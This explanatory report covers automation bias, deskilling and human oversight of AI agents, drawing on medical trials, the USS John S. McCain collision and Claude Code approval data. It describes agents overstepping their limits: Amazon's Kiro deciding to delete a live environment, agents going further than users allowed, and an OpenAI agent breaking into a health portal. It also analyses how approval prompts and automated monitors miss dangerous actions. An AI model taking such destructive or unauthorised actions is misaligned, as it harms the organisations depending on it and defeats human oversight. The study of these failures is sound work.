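Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors remain prone to it after a course on AI.

The 44 doctors, from medical institutions in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They were offered suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), but consulting them was optional. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received sound suggestions for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the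 suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians who graded the answers did not know which group each doctor was in.

| Measure | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, with margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

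These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 28 points.

The course did not make the doctors immune to bad advice. Whether it helped at all is unknown, because everyone in the trial had taken it. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so a doctor who spotted an error and ignored it would still have missed the help that the other group received. That help can be substantial. In a related trial by researchers in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. Some of the 14-point gap is therefore probably due to lost help, and the rest to misplaced trust.

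In the related trial, the model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. Those doctors must sometimes have rejected good advice or not asked for it. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies find that people distrust and override advice from algorithms, even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgement, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. A course that teaches only suspicion could therefore make diagnoses worse. Doctors need to learn to tell good advice from bad, which is harder than learning to trust or distrust all of it.

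Expertise in the subject only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers made up the suggestions, and real products may err less often. But if a system performs well in the first few weeks after launch, its users could come to trust it in the same way.

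A reminder at the moment of use may help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1, whose suggestions again contained errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated its suggestion. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Like any AI checker, the traffic light helps little with mistakes that the models share.

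### Practice in catching errors

The doctors' results are evidence against relying on a course that teaches only how to use a model, since even doctors who had lessons in critical evaluation remained vulnerable to its errors. The results are weaker evidence for any particular replacement, because none of these trials compared courses with and without practice in catching errors. *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* reports that the trial's entry rules called for hands-on practice with a language model, but a person can get useful answers from a model for hours without learning which wrong answers they accepted.

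Practising on planted errors gives people feedback that they rarely get in ordinary use. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion may never hear what happened to the patient, and will assume from the silence that the advice was good. In an exercise, the doctor learns of the mistake within minutes. Some medical schools have begun to try practical exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then practised with a chatbot.

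Organisations can make an exercise from their own past work by planting errors in it, copied from real ones where possible. Half the items should contain no error, or trainees will learn to reject everything. A short exercise is useful for practice but is a poor test of skill. With ten planted errors, someone who misses a quarter of errors in the long run would still get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts. Thirty planted errors make a better test, because even someone who misses only one error in ten would get a perfect score about as rarely.

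Time limits also affect how many errors reviewers catch. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. If reviewers will have only three minutes per case after launch, they will catch more errors in an untimed practice session than they will on the job.

### Experienced doctors after three months with AI

A reviewer usually needs some idea of the right answer to recognise a wrong one, and regular use of AI may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

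*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the AI was on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

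In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool was introduced to 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 6-point drop (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5) means that doctors found an adenoma in about one fewer patient in every 17. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was not clearly different from the original 28.4%. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

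The study has no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so something else could have caused the fall. The mix of patients may have changed, for example. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study period rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that differed. They also had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as one would expect if those high rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

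Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. To rule out other trends, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. If so, the doctors are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. It is more plausible, as the study also suggests, that they became less attentive once they were used to having help. That would call for a different remedy, because a refresher course does little for someone who has the skill but isn't looking as hard.

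Days without AI, which many organisations would use to protect staff skills, may work only if somebody measures the results and tells staff when those results get worse. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal". The evidence is too mixed to assume that AI weakens every expert's performance, but an organisation that measures its staff's unaided work before launch can later check whether their skills have declined.

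### Programmers who never learned the skill

AI may stop people who are new to a task from gaining skill at it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Half could use an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that saw their code and could write a complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to finish as fast as they could. They then took a quiz on the library without AI.

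Anthropic reports that programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who did not. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people relied on the assistant to write or repair the code, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, they asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. The fastest group handed over the whole task, took about 20 minutes and scored 39%. Asking for explanations may not have caused the higher scores, because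 people weren't randomly assigned to the patterns, and curious programmers may both ask better questions and learn more.

The experiment covered one library in a single session, with the quiz straight afterwards, so it provides little evidence about what people learn over months in a job. It also used an older assistant that answered questions in a chat window. Newer coding agents edit the files themselves, which leaves the programmer with even less to do.

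In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent produced more accurate games in less time, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. When all the students later had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it kept little of their advantage.

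Balepur and colleagues also found that, with the agent, students with weak coding knowledge produced games as accurate as those of students with strong knowledge, although the students' understanding of the code still differed widely. A manager who judges trainees by their finished work therefore could not tell which of them could supervise the agent. The manager would learn more by asking each trainee to explain a piece of the code or predict what a change to it would do.

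Working programmers report similar worries. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of those surveyed named loss of skills as a problem. Respondents to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they used AI, they read documentation and stepped through code with a debugger less often, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they said they found and fixed bugs about as much as before. Because these are self-reports, they cannot establish how much skill anyone has lost.

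If new staff will later check the AI's work, it would be safer to have them do some of that work by hand first, or to make them explain what the AI produced before they may use it. An organisation in a hurry will be tempted to let them use AI from their first day, because that is when it speeds them up most. The same goes for existing staff who move to unfamiliar work.

### The duty to train under EU law

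The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that require organisations to address their staff's understanding of AI. Article 4 originally required companies that provide AI systems and organisations that deploy them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a weaker duty, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

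Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates AI systems on their behalf, such as contractors. The measures must reflect what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. Organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

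Under Article 4, a hospital would probably have to do more than an advertising agency, because its use of AI affects patients. The article sets no minimum hours and requires neither an examination nor practice in responding to failures. An organisation could therefore meet the duty with a sensible introductory course and still have reviewers who miss most errors planted to test them.

EU lawmakers changed the rule because they considered a strict obligation unsuitable for some organisations and especially burdensome for smaller companies. Their concern is fair, since a five-person firm that uses AI to draft newsletters has little need to formally assess everyone's knowledge, and the trials with doctors give no reason to think that a compulsory course would by itself produce good reviewers. But the change makes it harder for people inside organisations to argue for more time. A training manager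 could once say that launching before staff knew enough would break the law, but the employer now only has to have taken suitable measures.

The new rule may become more specific in practice. The European Commission has to publish examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board has to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. If this guidance includes practice with realistic errors, cautious employers may train people that way even though the article does not require it.

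### Training for a model that will soon be replaced

Repeating a whole training course for every new model is impractical when the developer will replace each one in two months. A 20-hour course would take up about 6% of each person's working time over that period. If instructors needed three weeks to study the new model and teach everybody about it, staff would be untrained for about a third of its life. The organisation therefore has to work out which parts of the course need repeating.

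Knowledge of the subject should carry over to a new model. A doctor who can diagnose a patient unaided can check any model's answer, and experience gave the radiologists in Dratsch's study some protection against wrong suggestions. Habits such as forming a view before reading the AI's answer and checking claims against the original document should also carry over. Drills in stopping an agent, reversing its actions and telling the right person remain useful as long as the new model runs with the same controls and permissions.

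Detailed knowledge of the old model's weaknesses, and a sense of how often it is right on a given task, carry over badly to a new model and can even become harmful. A reviewer may have learned that a model often gets dates wrong but is reliable with names. If the next model is good with dates but sometimes confuses two customers with similar names, the reviewer will carefully check the dates and skim the names, much like a 737 pilot who moves to the MAX without hearing about MCAS. Browne and Bailey warn that an AI system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" later, and the same is true of the people who supervise it.

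Airlines handle new versions of an aircraft with "differences training", which covers only what has changed. An organisation could do the same for AI by keeping a few hundred past cases with known answers. Before each change of model, it would run the old and new models on all of them and look for kinds of error that the old one did not make. Staff would then practise on those errors. If the training took four hours instead of 20, it would use about 1% of their working time over two months.

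One weakness of this method is that past cases will not reveal failures in tasks that staff have only just started giving the model. Somebody also has to decide which differences matter, and the MAX case shows why that should not be a seller who benefits from a short list of differences. None of the experiments described here followed people from one model to the next, so how much training carries over is still a matter of judgement.

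Reviewers may need more practice in catching errors when the model is better, because they see fewer real ones to learn from. A reviewer who checks 40 cases a day sees two errors daily if the model is wrong once in 20 cases. If the next model is wrong once in 200, the reviewer sees one a week and may stop expecting any. Planted errors can make up for this, and staff can keep using them when the model changes.

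For some tasks, safe supervision depends on knowing in detail how the model fails. If staff cannot learn how a replacement model fails before it arrives, the organisation should keep the old model for those tasks for as long as the developer offers it, or have people do them without AI until the training is complete.

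## Role clarity and the authority to stop a system

A well-trained reviewer may notice that an AI agent has approved a wrong refund and still let it through, perhaps because refunds are a colleague's job that day, or because only a manager may pause the agent. Organisations often respond to such worries by promising "a human in the loop", meaning a person who is involved at some point between an AI system's decision and its effect. The promise doesn't specify who this person is, what they check, what information they have or whether they can reject the decision.

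Two hospitals where a doctor reviews the letters that an AI model writes to patients can both truthfully claim to have a human in the loop, even if the doctors have different control over what is sent. In one, the doctor might read each letter beside the patient's record, and no letter would leave without the doctor's approval. In the other, the doctor might see only the letter, and the software would send it at five o'clock whether or not anyone had read it.

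More precise terms make the difference visible:

- A role is the set of decisions and checks that belong to one person during a given period.
- Authority is the power to make a decision take effect without asking somebody else first. Authority to stop a system is the power to halt it on one's own judgement.
- Supervision is watching a system's work with enough information, time and authority to change what happens.

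By these definitions the doctor in the second hospital has a role but does not supervise the letters.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The destroyer's steering worked throughout, but for more than two minutes the sailor assigned to steer had no control of the rudder because another sailor had it without knowing.

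The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) that the Navy's ineffective oversight of the destroyer had led to poor training and inadequate operating procedures.

A year before the collision, technicians replaced the ship's traditional controls with touchscreens meant to let fewer sailors run the bridge. In a ProPublica investigation, Miller, Rose and colleagues report that the system raised so many false alarms that the captain, Alfredo Sanchez, stopped trusting it. At 04:36 on the day of the collision, Sanchez ordered the crew to switch the system to backup manual mode, which gave him more direct control.

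In the normal mode, steering moves between two stations only after sailors at both have pressed a button. Backup mode drops this requirement, so that sailors elsewhere can take over if, for example, an attack destroys the bridge. Sanchez did not realise that he had removed a safeguard. The rest of the sequence took less than five minutes, according to the timeline in the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*:

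- 05:19: The helmsman is struggling to steer and adjust the speed at once. Sanchez orders a sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over the speed. Nobody had discussed this change beforehand.
- 05:20:39: The lee helm station takes control of the steering by mistake, and the rudder moves to the centre. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right against a current, so the ship starts to drift left.
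- 05:21: The helmsman reports a loss of steering. Nobody works out that another station has it.
- 05:22:05: Sanchez orders the ship to slow down. The transfer has unlinked the two throttles, and the lee helmsman slows only the left propeller. The right one runs at its old speed for more than a minute, which sharpens the turn.
- 05:23:01 to 05:23:27: Steering passes to a station at the stern, back to the bridge and to the stern again. For a moment the stern station orders the rudder hard left.
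- 05:23:58: The tanker hits the destroyer's left side.

A red button at the helm would have returned the steering to the helmsman, and the board concluded that pressing it at the first sign of trouble would probably have prevented the collision. According to Soule, nobody did because the helmsman thought the button sent control to the stern, and the officer in charge of the watch skipped that step of the emergency procedure. She believed the system was still in backup manual mode, but the mode had changed when the steering moved. Professional Mariner reports that nobody ever pressed the button, but Miller and colleagues describe a sailor on the bridge pressing it near the end, also thinking it sent control to the stern, and so taking control away from the stern.

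The failures can be sorted as follows:

| Source | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Design | In backup mode, one station could take the steering without the other's consent. Only a small box of green text showed which station had it. The throttles on the touchscreen gave no physical sign that they were out of line. |
| Training | Sailors misunderstood the red button. The chief petty officer who trained them had received an hour of instruction at most. Some of the watch had learned on a different ship's controls. |
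| Roles | No supervisor ordered the steering transfer or knew about it. Nobody was checking how the lee helmsman carried out orders. Sanchez took over the manoeuvring orders without announcing it. |

The board did not use these headings. Its 27 findings, which PassageMaker reprints, include separate ones on design, procedures, training, fatigue and oversight, while the failures of role appear among those about the bridge team's conduct. Some failures fit two rows. For example, the lee helmsman was one of three watch members on loan from the cruiser Antietam. Another was the boatswain's mate of the watch, according to Marine Corps Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* (2017). The Navy had put that sailor in charge of both steering stations but had not formally trained them on the new console.

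Clearer roles might have saved the ship. If one person had been responsible for calling out which station held the steering after every transfer, the confusion could have ended within seconds. But that person would have had to find the small green text in the dark, and the 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of only 4.9 hours in the previous day. The lee helmsman had not slept that night. A design that required both sailors to confirm a transfer would have protected even an exhausted crew.

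After surveying its crews, the Navy has since decided to return destroyers to physical throttles (USNI News, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019). Captains now have to certify that their crews can move control between stations. The Navy also ordered every destroyer with the new system to have one sailor steer and another control the speed. Sanchez's order therefore soon became standard practice, but it was dangerous when he gave it because he did so without warning, in heavy traffic, to people who had hardly practised it.

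Sanchez's officers had less authority than they needed to prevent this. The navigator, the operations officer and the executive officer had all recommended bringing a larger, more specialised team to the bridge earlier. Sanchez declined because he wanted the crew to have more rest. His concern about fatigue was reasonable, and a ship cannot let every officer veto the captain in the middle of a manoeuvre. But Navy policy already called for the larger team in congested approaches, and a narrower rule requiring a captain to get a superior's agreement before going without it would not have threatened the captain's command.

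### Amazon's coding agent

In software, a "role" is also a set of permissions that determines what a person or program can do. Amazon and its critics disagree about how much a badly configured role explains an incident in December 2025.

The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system and the agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* explains that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and an internal review that Amazon has not published. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one of these people as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

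Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The incident affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. But the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

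These accounts are compatible on most of the facts. The permissions made it possible to delete the environment, and either a person or the AI system then chose to do it. Amazon's statement leaves unclear whether the engineer approved a bad plan or had set Kiro not to ask, in which case no human reviewed the deletion beforehand.

The statement also implies why no second person had to approve the change. Amazon began requiring peer review for access to production systems, the live ones that customers use, only after the incident. Before that, an engineer with the right permissions could apparently change such a system alone, as could an agent working under that engineer's role.

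Amazon is right that tighter permissions are the better remedy, because they limit the damage whoever makes the mistake. Its statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, that AI's involvement was a "coincidence" is less convincing. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, argued in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* that people have some understanding of what they should not do, while an AI system will use whatever resources it can reach. If so, an overly broad permission may be harmless for years when an engineer holds it and become dangerous when an agent inherits it. Ellis offered no data for this, and Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

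The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer under the new rule, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A colleague's approval is a real check if they know the system and see exactly what will be deleted, but it may not be if a busy teammate asks them to approve "environment fix".

In March 2026, outages on Amazon's shopping site at one point left customers unable to check out or see prices. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The Financial Times reported that an internal note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a lot at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell reportedly told staff by email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior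 engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune that staff discussed the outages at a regular weekly meeting, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. It also denied that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Tech Brew, citing CNBC, reports that somebody removed the reference to generative AI from the note before the meeting. Managers may have wanted to hide an embarrassing point, or they may have found that it was wrong. The public evidence shows only that a senior executive reportedly announced the sign-off rule and that Amazon denies having it, though several later commentaries treat the rule as established.

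Amazon links only one of the incidents to AI. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The agent only gave advice and a person decided whether to act on it, an arrangement that many organisations choose because it sounds safe. It failed here because the engineer apparently did not know that the advice came from an old page.

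A senior engineer's signature would not necessarily have helped, because a reviewer who sees only the proposed change may find nothing wrong with it. The reviewer would need to see the page the agent relied on and the date of that page. A sign-off rule also gives more work to the people with the least spare time, so it needs enough reviewers as well as the right ones.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

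In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why a person who watches an automated system often makes a poor safeguard. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where computers were taking over from people who had controlled the process by hand.

The argument starts with a designer who regards people as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. People keep the tasks the designer cannot automate, which tend to be the hardest. They have to watch the system for faults and take over when it fails.

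Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An expert who has only monitored the system for a year may be a beginner again when they have to operate it. Because the takeover comes when something has already gone wrong, it also requires more skill than usual. The person needs to know the current state of the process too. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to step in within seconds doesn't have time to do this.

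Watching is no easier, since experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring the person to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approving an agent's actions one by one could fail in the same way, because people can click to approve an action without checking it.

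Bainbridge's most serious objection is that people may be unable to judge the decisions they are asked to check. An organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people do, then asks a person to check them. The person cannot follow each decision in real time, so they can judge only whether the results seem acceptable overall. If people lack the ability to do even that, Bainbridge concludes, the monitor has "an impossible task". The final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

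Distrust of automation can be as harmful as inattention. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. Sanchez had an understandable reason for making a similar choice on the McCain, but the people on the bridge no longer knew the manual mode well enough to use it safely.

The paper bases its argument on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Its setting also differs from most office work. A chemical reaction continues while the operator thinks, but a refund can wait until morning, and a reviewer of AI-written code may have all afternoon. Bainbridge allows for this difference by recommending that a system shut itself down when stopping is simple and causes little disruption, so that people can then work out what happened. Many AI agents can be stopped more simply and with less disruption than an aircraft or a destroyer.

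Other remedies in the paper are harder to apply to AI agents. Bainbridge recommends alarms that sound when a value leaves its permitted range, but nobody can set a permitted range for every message an agent might send. Bainbridge also advises against artificially increasing the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. The same risk applies to planted errors. Organisations that use them should tell reviewers to expect tests, and should reveal each one soon afterwards so that nobody blames the system for it.

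### How often people approve an agent's requests

Some of the best figures on this kind of supervision come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and calls the resulting inattention "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

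A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped checking. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic tested the question that matters, which is whether people treat dangerous requests differently from safe ones.

Researchers hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check, in which another AI model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

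Approval works as a check only to the extent that people approve dangerous actions less often than safe ones. Testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, and users approve about 97% of all requests. If the two groups behave alike, an approved command is only about 11% less likely to be dangerous than the average requested command (86.4 ÷ 97 = 0.89). After 50 requests, when testers approve 95% of dangerous commands, the difference falls to about 2%, so approval is barely a check even though a person still has to give it.

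The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 instead of 937.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because customers get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and a developer who could lose a year's work might read more carefully. But the testers knew that the session was an evaluation, which usually makes people more careful. The true catch rate for developers at work could be well above 13.6%, but the decline during a session is harder to dismiss and fits what Bainbridge described.

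Claude Code's users behave differently when the agent shows them a whole plan before it starts. They reject 39% of plans, which shows that they read them. It does not show that they catch 39% of dangerous plans, because many rejections probably concern taste or a misunderstood request. Users see plans less often than commands, can read them in ordinary language, and have opinions about what they want the agent to do.

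The automated check also has weaknesses. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In these cases it usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had given permission. A user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without agreeing to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. People can face the same problem of authority. An employee told to "sort out the old accounts" may not know whether that includes deleting them.

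When the automated check blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge the cases the software could not settle, with little recent practice. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice makes sense despite the study, as long as such reviews are rare enough for people to take each one seriously.

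### Two hundred approvals an hour

An engineer who understands an AI agent, can see each of its commands in full and has a button to refuse them may still not be supervising it in any real sense. For example, if the engineer must approve or refuse 200 actions every hour, and the manager praises whoever has kept the queue shortest each week, the engineer has little time to check each action and is rewarded for deciding quickly.

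The engineer has the role, information and formal authority to refuse a command. But 200 actions an hour leaves 18 seconds for each. If investigating a suspicious command takes five minutes, about 17 others will build up in the meantime, and the engineer will look slow. Each refusal counts against the engineer, while the manager sees no benefit when a disaster is prevented.

At this pace, the engineer reaches the fiftieth request after 15 minutes, and the agent makes 1,600 requests in an eight-hour day. If four requests a day are dangerous and the engineer behaves like the testers late in a session, Anthropic's figures suggest the engineer would stop about one of the 20 dangerous requests made over five working days and approve the other 19.

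If nothing else changes, stopping one dangerous action a week is better than stopping none. But if colleagues relax their own checks, or the manager gives the agent broader permissions, the organisation could end up less safe than if it had admitted that nobody was checking. An automated check that performed as well as Anthropic's would stop about 18 of the 20.

The engineer is therefore not supervising the 200 actions, but could still supervise the agent by watching for patterns, such as a sudden rise in deletions, with the power to pause it immediately without asking permission. The engineer would still individually approve the few actions that nobody can undo. If the automated check and tighter permissions reduced these to ten an hour, the engineer would have six minutes for each.

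An organisation can settle much of this before launch by writing down who decides on each kind of action. For an agent that looks after a company's servers, part of the list might look like this:

| Action | Who decides | What they see | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log file | The agent | Nothing at the time; a record afterwards | The agent continues |
| Restart one server | The agent, up to a fixed number an hour | An alert when it reaches the limit | The agent stops at the limit |
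| Delete a live environment | The engineer on duty and a second engineer who did not start the task | Everything that would disappear, and the age of the last backup | Nothing is deleted |
| Pause the agent | Anyone on the team, alone | The button and the name of whoever will take over | Not applicable |

Such a list takes effort to maintain, and an agent will eventually attempt something that is not on it. The safest default is to require approval for any unlisted action, although this will slow the agent most in its first weeks, when managers are most eager to see results.

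The last row is the hardest to put into practice, though it is the easiest to write. Staff will learn whether they may really pause the agent by seeing what happens to the first person who pauses it needlessly. If the manager thanks that person and the team restarts the agent ten minutes later, others will probably pause it when they have doubts. If the manager instead asks why the queue is so long, they will wait until they are certain, which would have been too late on the McCain.

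## Accountability and the reporting of incidents

If nobody stops an AI system in time and somebody gets hurt, people will ask who was responsible, which may mean four different things. Suppose an AI tool writes up a clinic appointment and leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. The doctor signs the note without noticing. A week later a colleague prescribes penicillin, and the patient ends up in hospital.

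- Responsibility is the duty to do a task or see that somebody does it. The doctor was responsible for checking the note.
- Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it. The medical director who approved the tool has to explain why nobody tested it on patients with allergies, and may lose the post.
- Legal liability is exposure to compensation claims or punishment under the law. The clinic may have to pay the patient.
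- Blame is the judgement that somebody is at fault. Colleagues may blame the doctor within hours, before anyone knows what happened.

Blame and legal liability can fall on different people, or on nobody. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, the prime minister publicly blamed OpenAI, but the company had apparently broken no law.

An organisation can still be accountable for the result of a task it hands to an employee or a supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risks from their own use of AI. It helps to do this before launch, because an executive who knows they will have to explain a failure has a reason to ask difficult questions while there is still time to prevent one. After an accident, everyone has a reason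 to say that someone else made the decision.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can end up protecting a machine in the same way, because people blame the operator for the failure and keep trusting the technology. One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators took much of the blame even though their instruments were misleading.

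One reason operators are blamed for incidents is that their action comes last and is the easiest to find in the records, while the decisions that made it likely may be years old and spread over several departments. Blaming the operator is also convenient for the organisation and its supplier because they can go on using the system unchanged, but the next operator then works under the same conditions.

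Elish's cases show how blame can shift to the nearest person but not how often it does, and sometimes that person is at fault. A doctor who signed a note unread, despite having ten minutes, a recording of the appointment and the power to rewrite the note, had plenty of control, whereas the engineer in the previous section, with 18 seconds for each command, had very little. A fair test is whether another competent person with the same information, time and authority would probably have done the same. If so, disciplining the person will not prevent the next accident.

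One benefit of making people answer for an AI system's work is that they check it. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began to adopt AI tools. Staff remained answerable for AI-written code, so some reviewed it line by line. One said the work would be "a lot faster" otherwise. But staff also felt what Alami and colleagues call accountability anxiety, and pressure to use AI under unclear rules made it worse. The interviews can't show whether the extra checking caught more errors.

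### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a health service for military veterans. It offers staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician can paste in the details of a visit, ask for a draft note and copy the result into the patient's record.

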